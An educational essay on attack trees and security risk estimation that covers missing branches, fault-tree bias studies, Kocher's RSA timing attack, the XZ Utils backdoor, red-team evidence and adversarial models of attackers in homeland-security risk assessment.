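The effect is smaller if one route is much cheaper than the rest. The true costs on the customer database tree are $17,000, $30,000 and $45,000. With the same errors, the cheapest estimate averages $15,250, which is $1,750 too low. But one time in four, the analyst will conclude that the bribe is the cheapest attack and may spend the defense budget on the wrong route.

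A simple remedy is to have a second expert independently estimate the cost of whichever route came out cheapest. In the example with three equal routes, the new estimate will be $30,000 on average, because the analyst didn't use it to choose the route. This works only if the second expert doesn't share the first one's mistakes.

Estimates based on outdated methods err in the other direction. If a new technique the analyst hasn't heard of cuts the true cost of one $30,000 route to $3,000, the cheapest estimate is far too high. Omitted routes can have the same effect. An analyst can't count on random errors to offset this, because in the example they lower the result by a quarter, whereas new methods made Rivest's estimate wrong by a factor of quadrillions.

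### Keeping estimates useful

Even imperfect ranges help the analyst decide what to research. Suppose Route A of the customer database tree costs between $10,000 and $25,000, the bribe between $20,000 and $60,000, and Route C between $40,000 and $90,000. Either Route A or the bribe could be the cheapest, so both are worth researching further. Route C can't be the cheapest unless one of the ranges is wrong, so a more precise figure for it can wait. Experts' ranges tend to be too narrow, so it makes sense to widen them before ruling out any route.

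Each estimate should include its date, its method and the prices it is based on. Walker published every step of the SHA-1 forecast, and readers found two large mistakes within a day. Rivest gave his estimate without showing how he reached it, and 17 years later Atkins and colleagues could only guess at his method.

The note also makes it easier to tell when a leaf needs a new figure. Hardware prices fall gradually enough for an annual review, but a new method can change a cost suddenly, so the analyst should recalculate the tree as soon as one appears. Even a prompt update covers only published methods, so the published cost is an upper limit for attackers who can develop their own. In 2012, investigators found that the makers of the spy program Flame had forged a Microsoft signature using a secret attack on MD5, an older hash function.

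If a system has to stay secure for ten years, its owner needs to know what an attack will cost at the end of that time. Replacing a weak part can also take years. Five years before anyone produced a SHA-1 collision, the US standards agency advised against using SHA-1 where collisions matter, and many companies were still using it when the collision came.

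## Looking for missing branches

After the company replaced its login codes, the cheapest attack on its customer database was a $30,000 bribe. Now suppose that the company once left a backup of the database with a supplier. It has since changed suppliers, and nobody encrypted the backup or asked for it back. An attacker could get hold of it for $3,000, so the tree needs a fourth route:

- Get a copy of the customer database (OR): **$3,000**
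  - Route A: log in as an administrator: $62,000
  - Route B: bribe an employee: $30,000
  - Route C: take the data from the office: $45,000
  - Route D: get the old backup from the former supplier: $3,000

The company is as secure as it was yesterday. An attack through the backup already cost $3,000 before anyone thought of it, and the money spent on better login codes never changed that price.

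If an analyst leaves an alternative out of an OR node, the system can only look safer than it is, or just as safe. An attacker takes the cheapest route, and one more option can lower the minimum but never raise it:

min(w, x, y, z) ≤ min(w, x, y)

A missing step under an AND node has the opposite effect. It makes the attack look easier than it is, because the attacker must also complete the step the analyst forgot. In Route B, for example, the bribed employee also has to copy the database without setting off an alarm. If that costs another $10,000, Route B costs $40,000 in total. If copying it undetected is impossible, Route B doesn't work at all.

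The two mistakes also differ in how far they can move the root's cost. On the original three-route tree, a forgotten step in the bribe can't raise it above $45,000, however expensive the step is, because the attacker would switch to Route C, but a forgotten route can lower it to almost nothing.

Someone who claims that an attack is feasible should therefore ask critics to look for missing steps, and someone who claims that a system is safe should ask them to look for missing routes. Missing routes are harder to find, as the low recall of the student teams that used STRIDE suggests. Critics can check a proposed attack one step at a time, but they have no list of steps to work through when they look for a route that nobody has written down.

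### The car that won't start

In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in a 2012 book), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when a tree is incomplete. They showed college students a fault tree for a car that fails to start. The full version had six branches for different kinds of problem, plus "all other problems". Two other groups saw pruned versions that kept "all other problems" but only three of the six branches.

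The students had to imagine 100 trips delayed by at least a minute because the car wouldn't start, and estimate how many of the delays each category caused. The instructions warned them that the named categories probably didn't cover everything. If students who saw a pruned tree had allowed for what was missing, they would have moved the share of the deleted branches to "other". Slovic and colleagues give the average answers:

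| Share of failures | Full tree (93 students) | Pruned tree 1 (29 students) | Pruned tree 2 (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 0.264 | 0.432 | deleted |
| Starting system | 0.195 | deleted | 0.357 |
| Fuel system | 0.193 | 0.309 | deleted |
| Ignition system | 0.144 | deleted | 0.343 |
| Engine | 0.076 | 0.116 | deleted |
| Mischief | 0.051 | deleted | 0.073 |
| Other | 0.078 | 0.140 | 0.227 |
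| What "other" should have been | | 0.468 | 0.611 |

On the first pruned tree, the share students gave to "other" should have risen sixfold, from 0.078 to 0.468, but it less than doubled. They moved only about a sixth of the missing share to "other" and spread the rest over the branches they could see. On the second pruned tree, they moved a little over a quarter of it to "other".

The researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. The thirteen who saw the full tree gave "other" 0.060. The sixteen who saw the first pruned tree gave "other" 0.215, when the correct figure was 0.441. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 40% of the missing share to "other" and the students only 16%. But the groups were small, and the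 mechanics still fell well short of the correct figure.

In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start overall. So a missing OR branch both distorts the calculation and makes readers feel there is less to worry about.

Nobody in these experiments had to name a missing branch, so the results don't measure how good mechanics are at finding one. They do suggest that a tree's appearing complete is poor evidence that it is. An attack tree can be even more misleading than the pruned car trees, because it usually has no "other" branch. Adding one is a useful reminder that branches may be missing, though nobody can say what it would cost an attacker to use it.

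### Why "other" stays small

The original explanation was availability. People judge something to be common if examples come to mind easily, and seeing a branch listed brings examples of it to mind. Dubé-Rioux and Russo argued in *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment* (1988) that this explains the mistake among professionals too. If they are right, the remedy is to get people to think of specific unlisted causes before they estimate anything.

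But there are other possible explanations. Because the categories are ambiguous, a student who sees no branch for the starting system might count a corroded cable as a battery problem, which would shrink "other". Or students might find the tree credible and reasonably assume that whoever drew it had included the main causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tried to separate these explanations. They varied how credible the story behind the tree was, and separately observed which causes people came up with and how they sorted them.

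Availability was a broad problem, and any ambiguity that a tree's designers couldn't remove added to it. None of the effect came from credibility. Defining each branch clearly should therefore help a little. Telling readers that the tree may be incomplete probably won't help much, and the warning in the 1978 instructions didn't prevent the mistake.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, proposed a different mechanism, in which people start by giving every listed category an equal share, then adjust toward what they believe but don't go far enough. Each category starts at about 0.14 (1/7) when there are seven and at 0.25 when there are four, so battery, fuel and engine together start at 0.43 on the full tree and at 0.75 on the first pruned tree, before any adjustment. This also explains another result from 1978, that a branch seems more important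 when the tree shows it as two separate branches, since it then gets two shares.

In five studies, Fox and Clemen found the bias with both separate events and continuous quantities. People who knew more about the subject were less biased, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed the bias. Fox and Clemen concluded that availability and ambiguity can't fully explain it.

Equal shares can't fully account for the car experiment either. On a tree with four categories, "other" would start at 0.25, and adjusting toward 0.468 would have raised it. Students gave it 0.140, so something else must have lowered their estimate, and availability is the obvious candidate.

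The tendency toward equal shares is probably real but smaller than it first seemed. *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing* (Espinosa, 2025) describes how Ding and Feldman repeated an earlier experiment on this tendency with 603 participants in the United States. Seven of the eleven effects they measured were in the same direction as in the original experiment but weaker, and two were indistinguishable from zero.

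If experts tend to give each branch an equal share of the probability, no way of drawing the tree is neutral. To check for this, an analyst can show one expert "attacks over the network" as a single branch and another expert the same attacks as three branches. If the estimates differ a lot, they depend on the drawing. According to *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, asking for a range instead of a single number doesn't remove the bias, although some people widen their range when two ways of dividing the possibilities conflict. In *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016) try to correct the answers afterward by treating each one as a weighted mix of the expert's real belief, the equal share and the expert's answers to earlier questions.

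All these corrections apply to estimates of how large the missing part is, so the company can't use them to find out that its backup is in somebody else's storeroom.

### Timing attacks on encryption

In 1996, an analyst drawing a tree for "learn a secret encryption key" might have included solving the mathematical problem behind the cipher, breaking into the computer and bribing its owner. Kocher's *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* added a different kind of route, measuring how long the computer takes to answer.

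In RSA and some related systems, the computer raises a message y to a secret power x and takes the remainder after dividing by a public number n. A simple program works through the binary digits of x one at a time. If a digit is 1, it does an extra multiplication by y, which takes slightly more or less time depending on the numbers involved.

Suppose an attacker has recorded many messages and response times, and already knows the first few digits of x. The attacker can then find the next digit:

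1. Repeat the computer's calculation for each message as far as the known digits go.
2. Guess that the next digit is 0, work out how long the next step would take for each message, and subtract all the time accounted for so far from the measured total.
3. Do the same for a guess of 1.
4. Keep the guess that leaves the remaining times varying less from message to message.

The variance of the remaining times falls after a correct guess, because the guess removes a source of variation, and rises after a wrong one, which subtracts times unrelated to what the computer did. The attacker can also detect a wrong digit because none of the later guesses fit.

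Kocher tested the idea with a cryptography toolkit on an ordinary PC. A secret-key operation took about 0.42 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.000235 seconds. With 250 timings, the correct guess left the smaller variance in 88% of comparisons. The attacker needed only about four times as much computation as the victim, apart from work wasted on wrong guesses. Attacks on some faster versions of RSA were still theoretical, but Kocher warned in his announcement, *Timing cryptanalysis of RSA, DH, DSS* (1995), that quite a few existing products might be at risk.

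Estimates of how long it takes to factor a large number didn't help here, because the attacker doesn't factor anything. The mathematical description of the cipher includes the message that goes in and the result that comes out, but not how long the computation takes.

Specialists already knew that timing could leak information out of a protected area, but Kocher writes that intuition suggested a cipher would leak only a little, such as how many of the key's bits are ones. They had thought of the branch but underestimated what an attacker could do with it.

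Kocher recommends studying every channel that can carry information from a secure area to the outside. Analysts could apply this to a data flow diagram by asking what an outsider can observe about each process besides its intended output. The answers would include response time, power consumption and electromagnetic radiation. This would have identified timing as a possible leak, but only an experiment or a calculation could show that an attacker could recover the whole key from it.

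Calculation matters for the defense as well. Adding random delays seems an obvious fix, but the number of measurements an attacker needs grows only with the square of the noise. If 1,000 timings are enough when the standard deviation is 10 milliseconds, random delays with a standard deviation of a full second raise the number to about

(1,000 / 10)² × 1,000 = 10 million

which is more than most attackers could collect but, in Kocher's view, not an adequate margin. A better defense is for the computer to multiply each message by a secret random number first and correct the result afterward. The attacker then no longer knows which numbers the computer is working with and can't predict the time of any step.

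### The XZ Utils backdoor

In early 2024, the software developer Andres Freund noticed that remote logins on some test machines had slowed, with a failed login taking 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) traced the delay to hidden code in XZ Utils, a free set of file-compression tools. Someone with the right key could have used the code to run commands on affected servers without logging in.

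The attacker had spent more than two years preparing, as Russ Cox recounts in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). A contributor called "Jia Tan" sent a harmless improvement in October 2021, then many more. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed its overstretched volunteer maintainer to hand over control. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 published a release alone. In February 2024 Jia Tan added the backdoor, hidden in files that looked like test data.

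Most of the affected versions of Linux were still prereleases, so the damage was limited. It could have been enormous, since nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used XZ Utils, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026).

An attack tree for a Linux server might have the root "run commands without permission". A careful analyst would include stolen passwords and flaws in OpenSSH, the program that handles remote logins, but probably not becoming a trusted volunteer on a compression project like XZ. OpenSSH doesn't use XZ's code directly. Debian and several other distributions had modified OpenSSH to work with another system component, which relied on XZ. The developers of OpenSSH could therefore have diagrammed their own program accurately and still left XZ out.

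Security engineers knew in general that someone could plant malicious code in software that others rely on, but they had not connected this threat to the login program. Analysts could have found the connection by listing everything the program loads on a real server, including indirect dependencies, and asking who can change each item. A month before the attack was discovered, a developer who was trimming unnecessary dependencies proposed removing the link to XZ, which Cox thinks would have defeated the attack.

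*On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) discusses possible defenses against each stage of the attack. A reviewer could have compared the published release with the public source code, because part of the backdoor was only in the release. But such releases normally contain some extra files, so the reviewer would have had to notice that one of them differed from its usual version. Requiring two people to approve every release would have made the attack harder even if nobody suspected Jia Tan.

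It would have been much harder to catch the attack by judging the contributor. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) reports that participants at a 2025 government meeting on software supply chains stressed the need to know who develops the software they use. But "Jia Tan" did good work under an invented identity, and *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) concludes that even with hindsight such behavior is difficult to distinguish from an enthusiastic volunteer's. Any of these checks looks good when someone designs it around a past attack, and a fair test would also count the honest volunteers the check drives away.

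In both cases, the description of the system had a gap before anyone started listing attacks. Slovic and colleagues collected similar examples from engineering. The DC-10 airliner's designers hadn't realized that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical cables ran close together. Analysts could have found these problems by tracing the physical layout, which a correct diagram of each separate system might not show.

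### Second trees and longer lists

If a second team builds its own tree without seeing the first one, the overlap between the two trees gives a rough idea of how many branches both teams missed. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches.

At the truck maker, one team found 12 valid threats and the other found 13, with 6 in common. The second team found half of the first team's threats, so it may have found about half of all threats, which would make the total

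12 × 13 / 6 = 26

Together the teams found 19, so about 7 would still be missing. At the self-driving company, the same calculation gives 40 × 32 / 14, or about 91 threats, of which the two teams found 58.

These figures are rough because they assume that the teams work independently and that every threat is equally easy to find. If both teams notice the same obvious threats and overlook the same obscure ones, the overlap is large and the estimate is too low. Two teams of cryptographers in 1990 might have listed the same threats and both left out timing attacks. It is therefore better to choose a second team with different knowledge, such as people who run the building or people who handle contracts, who might remember the supplier with the backup.

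The people who built the tree also shouldn't approve it. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) lists having the same experts supply and then validate the numbers as a common failure of risk models.

Researchers have started to measure omissions against answer keys. *Specification-Driven Development Benchmark* (2026) compared a generated threat model with a hidden list of 11 threats. The threat model fully covered 5 and partly covered the other 6. Its recall is 45% if only full matches count and 100% if partial matches also count, so the result depends mostly on how researchers score partial matches. The hidden list could also have been incomplete.

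*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) uses programs with known security flaws to check whether a method finds real flaws, rather than whether it agrees with one expert's report. ThreMoLIA, a newer tool, covered substantially more of the flaws than an established one based on STRIDE, though the researchers tested only two programs. A company could test its analysts the same way before relying on them. But such a test can't cover kinds of flaws that its designers don't know about.

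An easier approach is to ask the first team for more ideas, but this can mislead the team if it then uses the exercise to judge how complete the tree is. In an experiment reported in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who had to list more reasons for a failure gave "other" a smaller share than people who listed fewer. They found the longer task difficult, and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that there wasn't much left to find. People who knew the subject well relied more on the causes they had recalled.

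Asking for more attacks is still worthwhile, because even one good suggestion can change the value at the root. The analyst should add the suggestions to the tree and ignore the team's feeling that it has run out of ideas.

### Incident records

Analysts can also try to trace past attacks on similar organizations through the tree. If an attack that worked elsewhere has no path on the tree, either a branch is missing or the company has a defense that the analyst should write down. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Threat Modeling with ATT&CK* recommends building records of real attacks into threat modeling from the start. For a stricter test, the analyst can set some incidents aside while building the tree and then count how many the finished tree covers.

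This is a good way to find branches that other people already know about, but it can't find the first attack of its kind. No list of incidents available in 1995 would have suggested timing a cipher, and Cox describes the XZ attack as apparently the first serious known supply chain attack on widely used open source software.

Records can even narrow the range of dangers people imagine. Slovic and colleagues cite a study of people living on flood plains, who tended to treat the worst flood they remembered as the worst that could happen. A company that has only dealt with stolen passwords may come to think security is only about passwords.

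Few researchers have compared threat models with later incidents. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* gives this as one reason for having only moderate confidence that the models work beyond the cases they were built for.

### A trial in New York

The best field evidence comes from New York City Cyber Command, which protects the city government's computers. *The Battle for New York*, a 2018 USENIX Security paper by Stevens, Votipka and colleagues, describes how they taught threat modeling to 25 Cyber Command staff in 2017. Those 25 made up 37% of the workforce, and none had used a threat modeling method at work before.

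The staff learned a method from military planning. Each person names the asset the rest of their work depends on, lists what it has to do and what it needs in order to do it, and considers what could make each need fail. They then work out who or what could cause the failure and how to prevent it. The staff had an hour of group training and an hour-long individual session in which they applied the method to their own jobs. The analysis took 37 minutes on average.

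They proposed 147 defensive measures. By their own account, 33% were new, 31% improved on something the city already had, and 36% were already in place. Two senior leaders judged that 24 of the 25 defense plans would address the threats they described, and that 16 were detailed enough to carry out immediately. The leaders rejected a fake plan that the researchers had included to check that they were paying attention.

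After 30 days, 20 participants were using the method regularly. The researchers then examined security records for the 120 days after the training:

- The city had installed monitoring software on 1,331 computers that it had not monitored before. The software detected 541 intrusion attempts, of which 59 were critical.
- It had added a second login factor to 80 accounts. This stopped attackers from taking over five accounts with special privileges.
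- It had invited 17 outside researchers to look for flaws in a public web service for 24 hours. They found three that the city didn't know about.

These are real improvements, and most came from basic measures. The city had been following the usual security standards, but those had not led it to monitor these computers or protect these accounts.

However, the study had no comparison group. Staff who spent two hours discussing security in some other way might have proposed many of the same measures, and new monitoring software will detect attacks on almost any large network. Some of the 541 attempts may also have been reinfections. The participants were volunteers, and the researchers tested only one method. The results are good evidence that the exercise was worth the time, but they can't show how many threats the staff missed.

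They do give some support to asking different kinds of people. Of the 18 technicians, 16 chose a technical tool such as a firewall or a server as the asset everything depended on. Four of six people in supporting roles chose things like relationships, funding or policies. Some of them pointed out that the city's security relied on personal trust between officials, which could disappear when people left, and proposed written agreements instead. A tree drawn only by the technicians would probably have left out this reliance on trust.

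### Red teams

A red team is a group that a company hires or forms to attack it as a real adversary would. Its members don't have to follow the company's attack tree, so they may find a route the analysts never considered. Intelligence agencies use red teams for similar reasons. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which applies intelligence methods to AI risks, cites a CIA manual that recommends both red teams and a systematic check of key assumptions. The manual recommends them because analysts tend to see what they expect and resist changing their framework.

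If the red team gets in, the company knows that the steps in that attack path work together, but the path may still be missing an AND step. For example, if the company gave the team an employee's laptop to start from, a real attacker would first have to get one.

If the team fails, the result depends on how likely it was to succeed if a way in existed. Suppose the company thinks there is a 50% chance that its system has a weakness a skilled attacker could use. It also believes the red team would find such a weakness 80% of the time. After a failed attempt, the chance that there is a weakness falls to

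(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.17

Suppose there is a 50% chance that an attack tree is missing a workable route, and a team would find that route 30% of the time if it existed. If the team searches and finds nothing, the chance falls only to 41%. For routes the team wasn't allowed to try, it stays at 50%.

Red teams often have a few weeks, a fixed budget and a contract that rules out bribery, blackmail and attacks on other companies. Real attackers can take years, as Jia Tan did, and search for the route that everyone else overlooked. If a second red team also fails to break in, its failure adds less evidence of security than the first team's did if it has the same skills and works under the same rules. A company can test a team by planting a few weaknesses and counting how many the team finds, but the result is weak evidence of how well the team would find unfamiliar kinds of attack.

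The company should therefore write down what the team tried, for how long and with what help, and mark the results on the tree. Suppose four people spent three weeks trying to reach the customer database and failed to log in as an administrator or get into the office. The company can then be more confident in its figures for Routes A and C. The team's contract ruled out bribing employees and approaching former suppliers, so the company's estimates stay at $30,000 for the bribe and $3,000 for the backup.

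## Allowing for an attacker who chooses and adapts

Improving a reactor's pump doesn't make its valves more likely to stick, so an analyst can give each branch of an event tree a probability and leave the other branches alone when one part gets better. But if burglars find a new lock on the front door, some will try a window. An analyst who keeps the old probability for the window will count those burglaries as prevented.

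Take the customer database as it was before the company replaced its login codes, and suppose the company has recovered the old backup. Logging in as an administrator works 40% of the time, bribing an employee 30%, and taking the data from the office 6%. From past incidents, an analyst estimates that 80% of attackers try to log in, 15% try a bribe and 5% try the office. An attack then succeeds with probability

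0.80 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.06 ≈ 0.37

The company can afford only one of two defenses. A stronger login would cut the success rate of Route A from 40% to 5%. An alarm on bulk copying would stop half of the attempts to copy the database over the network, whether by an intruder or a bribed employee, but it would not prevent the theft of a disk. The table shows the chance that an attack succeeds.

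| | Attackers keep to their old routes | Attackers take the best route left |
|---|---|---|
| No new defense | 37% | 40% |
| Stronger login | 9% | 30% |
| Alarm on bulk copying | 19% | 20% |

If attackers can switch routes, the alarm prevents half of the successful attacks, because it protects a step that two of the routes share. The stronger login prevents only a quarter, since attackers turn to bribery. With fixed probabilities, the login looks like the obvious purchase, because it prevents three quarters.

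### The 2006 bioterrorism assessment

In 2004, a presidential directive required the US government to assess biological threats every two years. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) finished its first assessment in 2006 and asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to review the method. DHS and the Council disagreed about whether an event tree can represent an opponent who thinks.

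The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006* describes the tree as having 17 stages in chronological order. Twelve were choices by the attackers, and the other five were chances for the authorities to detect or stop them. Experts supplied a probability for every branch, including the attackers' choices. A computer multiplied the probabilities along each path by the number of deaths the experts expected, then added up the paths to rank 28 possible weapons by risk.

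In its 2008 review, the Council objected that the probability of an attacker's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input." If scientists discovered that one of the weapons was far deadlier than previously thought, the analysts would raise the expected deaths but keep the experts' original estimate of how likely attackers were to choose it. The probabilities would also go out of date after the first attack, because both sides would change their plans.

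The Council also criticized DHS for scaling the results so that all the risks added up to 1. If a new defense cut the expected deaths from every weapon by two-thirds, none of the published numbers would change. The experts had also given a range of possible values for each probability. The Council showed that this extra work was unnecessary for calculating the expected risk, which depended only on the average of each range. It advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it.

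In the commentary *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, five members of the review committee (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) imagine experts using the same method before September 11, 2001. The experts would have given small probabilities to the World Trade Center as a target and to airliners as weapons, and multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant.

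This analogy proves less than it seems to. Any single plot described in enough detail is unlikely in advance, but the total probability over all plots can still be sensible. The more serious problem is that the 2006 tree had no rule that made attackers more likely to choose an attack because it would do more damage.

### The department's reply

DHS (2008) said in a written reply to a draft of the review that intelligence analysts had already considered the attackers' aims and reasoning when they gave their probabilities. One member of the Council's committee had accepted in a meeting that analysts could do this. But others can't check reasoning that an analyst did privately and reported as a single number.

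DHS also criticized the Council's alternative models for assuming that attackers know which choices will do the most damage. But an attack of this kind has many difficult steps, and even the government's own models could not always predict the outcome. A realistic model would use the damage that attackers *expect* to do, and DHS doubted that anyone could get the data for that.

DHS had run a simpler analysis alongside the event tree, which confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities. The two analyses may share some mistakes, since DHS was responsible for both, but their agreement suggests that the ranking did not depend entirely on the tree's details. DHS also complained that the Council's interim report had called the method "adequate but incomplete." The Council said it had changed its mind after reading the full assessment.

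DHS had Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt poll seven experts in risk and decision analysis. Five agreed that event trees are useful for studying terrorism. The other two had reservations about using probabilistic analysis alone and wanted to add other methods. The seven may not have known the 2006 assessment, so the poll is weak evidence that DHS had done it well. The poll also doesn't contradict the Council's final report, which recommended other models in addition to event trees.

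Ezell and von Winterfeldt defended probabilities in a note attached to the reply, and Ezell and other colleagues, including the assessment's manager, published much the same argument in 2010. They measure risk as

risk = (chance of an attack) × (chance that it succeeds) × (loss if it succeeds)

They admit that the first factor is by far the hardest to estimate, but experts can often tell which of two attacks is more likely, for example because one is technically much easier. In their view, every probability depends on what the experts know and on the defenses already in place, whether the event is a terrorist attack or an engineering failure. When the defenses change, the experts should estimate again.

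That would fix the mistake in the customer database example. An analyst considering the stronger login would ask what attackers will do next and raise the probability of a bribe. But to do this, the analyst has to work out the attacker's choice, which is what the Council wanted DHS to do openly. Ten possible defenses also make 1,024 combinations, too many for experts to give a fresh set of probabilities for each one, but an analyst can calculate them from a model of the attacker's goals.

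### Treating the attacker's choice as a decision

Gregory Parnell, who had chaired the Council's committee, developed one of its alternatives further with two colleagues. Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2010), in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, compare ordinary probabilistic analysis with a "defender-attacker-defender" model. The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* sets out the moves in a model of this kind:

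1. The defender chooses a set of defenses, *d*, that is too large to hide.
2. The attacker sees them and chooses the attack, *a*, that will do the most damage.
3. The defender limits the damage with some response, *m*, using whatever the first move has put in place.

If D is the expected damage before the response and M is the amount that the response saves, the defender is looking for

min over *d*, max over *a*, min over *m* of [D(*d*, *a*) − M(*d*, *a*, *m*)]

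The analyst can represent an attacker who chooses and adapts with a decision tree, which is an event tree with added nodes where somebody makes a choice. The analyst calculates expected damage by starting at the end of the tree and working backward. At a chance node, such as whether a piece of equipment works, the analyst averages the damage across the branches, weighted by their probabilities. At an attacker's node, the analyst takes the branch with the most expected damage, and at a defender's node, the branch with the least.

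The ranking of risks can change completely, as these invented figures show:

| Attack | Experts' probability that attackers choose it | Expected damage if they do | Risk with fixed probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.70 | $20 million | $14 million |
| Medium | 0.25 | $40 million | $10 million |
| Large | 0.05 | $100 million | $5 million |

With fixed probabilities, the small attack is the greatest risk and the total expected damage is $29 million. In the decision model, the attacker chooses the large attack, so it moves from last place to first and the expected damage is $100 million. Given the same damage figures, fixed probabilities can never give a higher total than the decision model, because an average can't be higher than the largest number in it. Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk* (2009) quotes Parnell as saying that the usual method "can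 provide a different risk ranking and may underestimate the risk."

Whether it is an underestimate depends on the objection DHS raised. If the attackers wrongly believe that the large attack would do only $30 million of damage, they will choose the medium one, and the expected damage is $40 million. The Council accepts that its approach is conservative and considers this good management. An attacker who has other aims, or who misjudges the options, will do no more damage than the model predicts. But the defender may waste money preparing for a worst case that nobody would attempt.

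Red-team exercises can show how people choose when they have limited information and must agree as a group. The Council recommends them as an inexpensive way to discover what the defender has overlooked about the opponent, but notes that they don't show how to divide a budget among defenses.

The decision model also leaves out how often attackers strike, a stage the Council removes to turn the 2006 event tree into a decision tree. An analyst can then compare attacks and defenses with each other, but can't tell the government whether to spend its next million on terrorism or on floods. Parnell and his coauthors still use probabilities for attackers' capabilities, targets' weaknesses and the consequences of an attack.

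A third approach, adversarial risk analysis, accounts for the defender's uncertainty about the attacker. According to *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* (2019), it combines game theory with risk analysis but does not assume that both sides have the same knowledge. The defender considers what the attacker might want and believe, then uses this to estimate the probability of each attack under each possible defense.

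On the customer database, suppose that a share *s* of attackers take the best remaining route and the rest always try to log in. With the stronger login, an attack succeeds with probability

0.30*s* + 0.05(1 − *s*)

With the alarm, the figure is 0.20 whatever *s* is, because logging in is still the best route. The two defenses are equally good when *s* = 0.6, so the company only has to judge whether more or less than 60% of attackers would switch.

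*A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* (Merrick and Parnell, 2011) applied event trees, decision trees, game theory and combined methods to the same problem, screening shipping containers for radioactive material. The methods differed significantly in their assumptions and results. Static methods are still common. *Cyber Defense Effectiveness Evaluation for ICS Under Uncertainty* (2026), on industrial control systems, cites a recent review that found that most traditional risk evaluation methods are static.

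### What the attacker can find out

Gerald Brown, another member of the Council's committee, and his coauthor Tony Cox answered the 2010 article with *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011). They argue that attackers act on their own knowledge, so even an excellent estimate based on the defender's knowledge can lead to the wrong defense.

In one of their examples, an attacker can try plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. If either succeeds, a million people die. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or partly against both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. Since B is more likely to succeed, the defender might put everything into protecting against B.

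Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. If it will, which happens 60% of the time, the attacker uses B. Otherwise the attacker falls back on A. The expected number of lives saved is then

- protecting only against B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000
- protecting partly against both: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

If the attacker can't test B, partial protection against both saves only 480,000 lives, and concentrating on B is the better defense. The best defense therefore depends on whether the attacker can test B first, even though the defender and the attacker agree on the odds in both cases.

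Brown and Cox also suggest that better information can make attackers less of a threat, because an attacker who can test both plans gives up if neither will work, which happens 28% of the time. But by the same figures, that attacker succeeds 72% of the time, compared with 60% for one who can't test anything.

Another of their examples shows how accurate records of past attacks can mislead. The figures are hypothetical:

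| Successful attacks | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Less skilled attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

A defender who sees only the bottom row will protect against plan A, which seems to work four times as often as plan B. But within each group, B works about twice as often as A. Plan A looks more dangerous because skilled attackers have nearly always used it. If the new defenses make skilled attackers switch to B, they will succeed more often than before.

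Publishing an estimate can also make it wrong. If attackers learn which attack the defender thinks is most likely, they may avoid it because they expect the defender to be ready.

A defender can make use of the fact that attackers watch. Suppose one guard has to protect two storerooms, with $3,000 worth of goods in one and $1,000 worth in the other. If the guard always stands at the first, a thief who has noticed this takes $1,000 from the second. If the guard instead picks a room at random each night, choosing the first three times out of four, the thief can expect

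- first room: 1/4 × $3,000 = $750
- second room: 3/4 × $1,000 = $750

and has no better option. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy. It works only if the thief can't see where the guard is that night, so it suits patrols and inspections better than walls.

### Does an attacker need only one way in?

People in security often say that an attacker has to find only one way in, while the defender has to block them all. This is correct for an OR node. If a system has 20 routes and the defender has a 95% chance of blocking each one, independently of the others, the chance of blocking them all is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Attackers also look for routes the defender forgot, such as a backup still held by a former supplier.

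But most routes contain AND nodes, where the attacker has to get every step right. An intruder who needs ten steps, each with a 10% chance of setting off an alarm, completes them unnoticed only 35% of the time. One alarm can be enough to stop the attack if somebody reacts in time. The XZ Utils backdoor took more than two years to prepare and failed because one developer looked into slow logins.

An open route is also useless to an attacker who doesn't know which one it is. Suppose 19 of the 20 routes are blocked, the attacker tries them in random order, and each failed attempt has a 10% chance of ending in arrest. The chance of finding the open route before that happens is

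(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁹) / 20 ≈ 0.44

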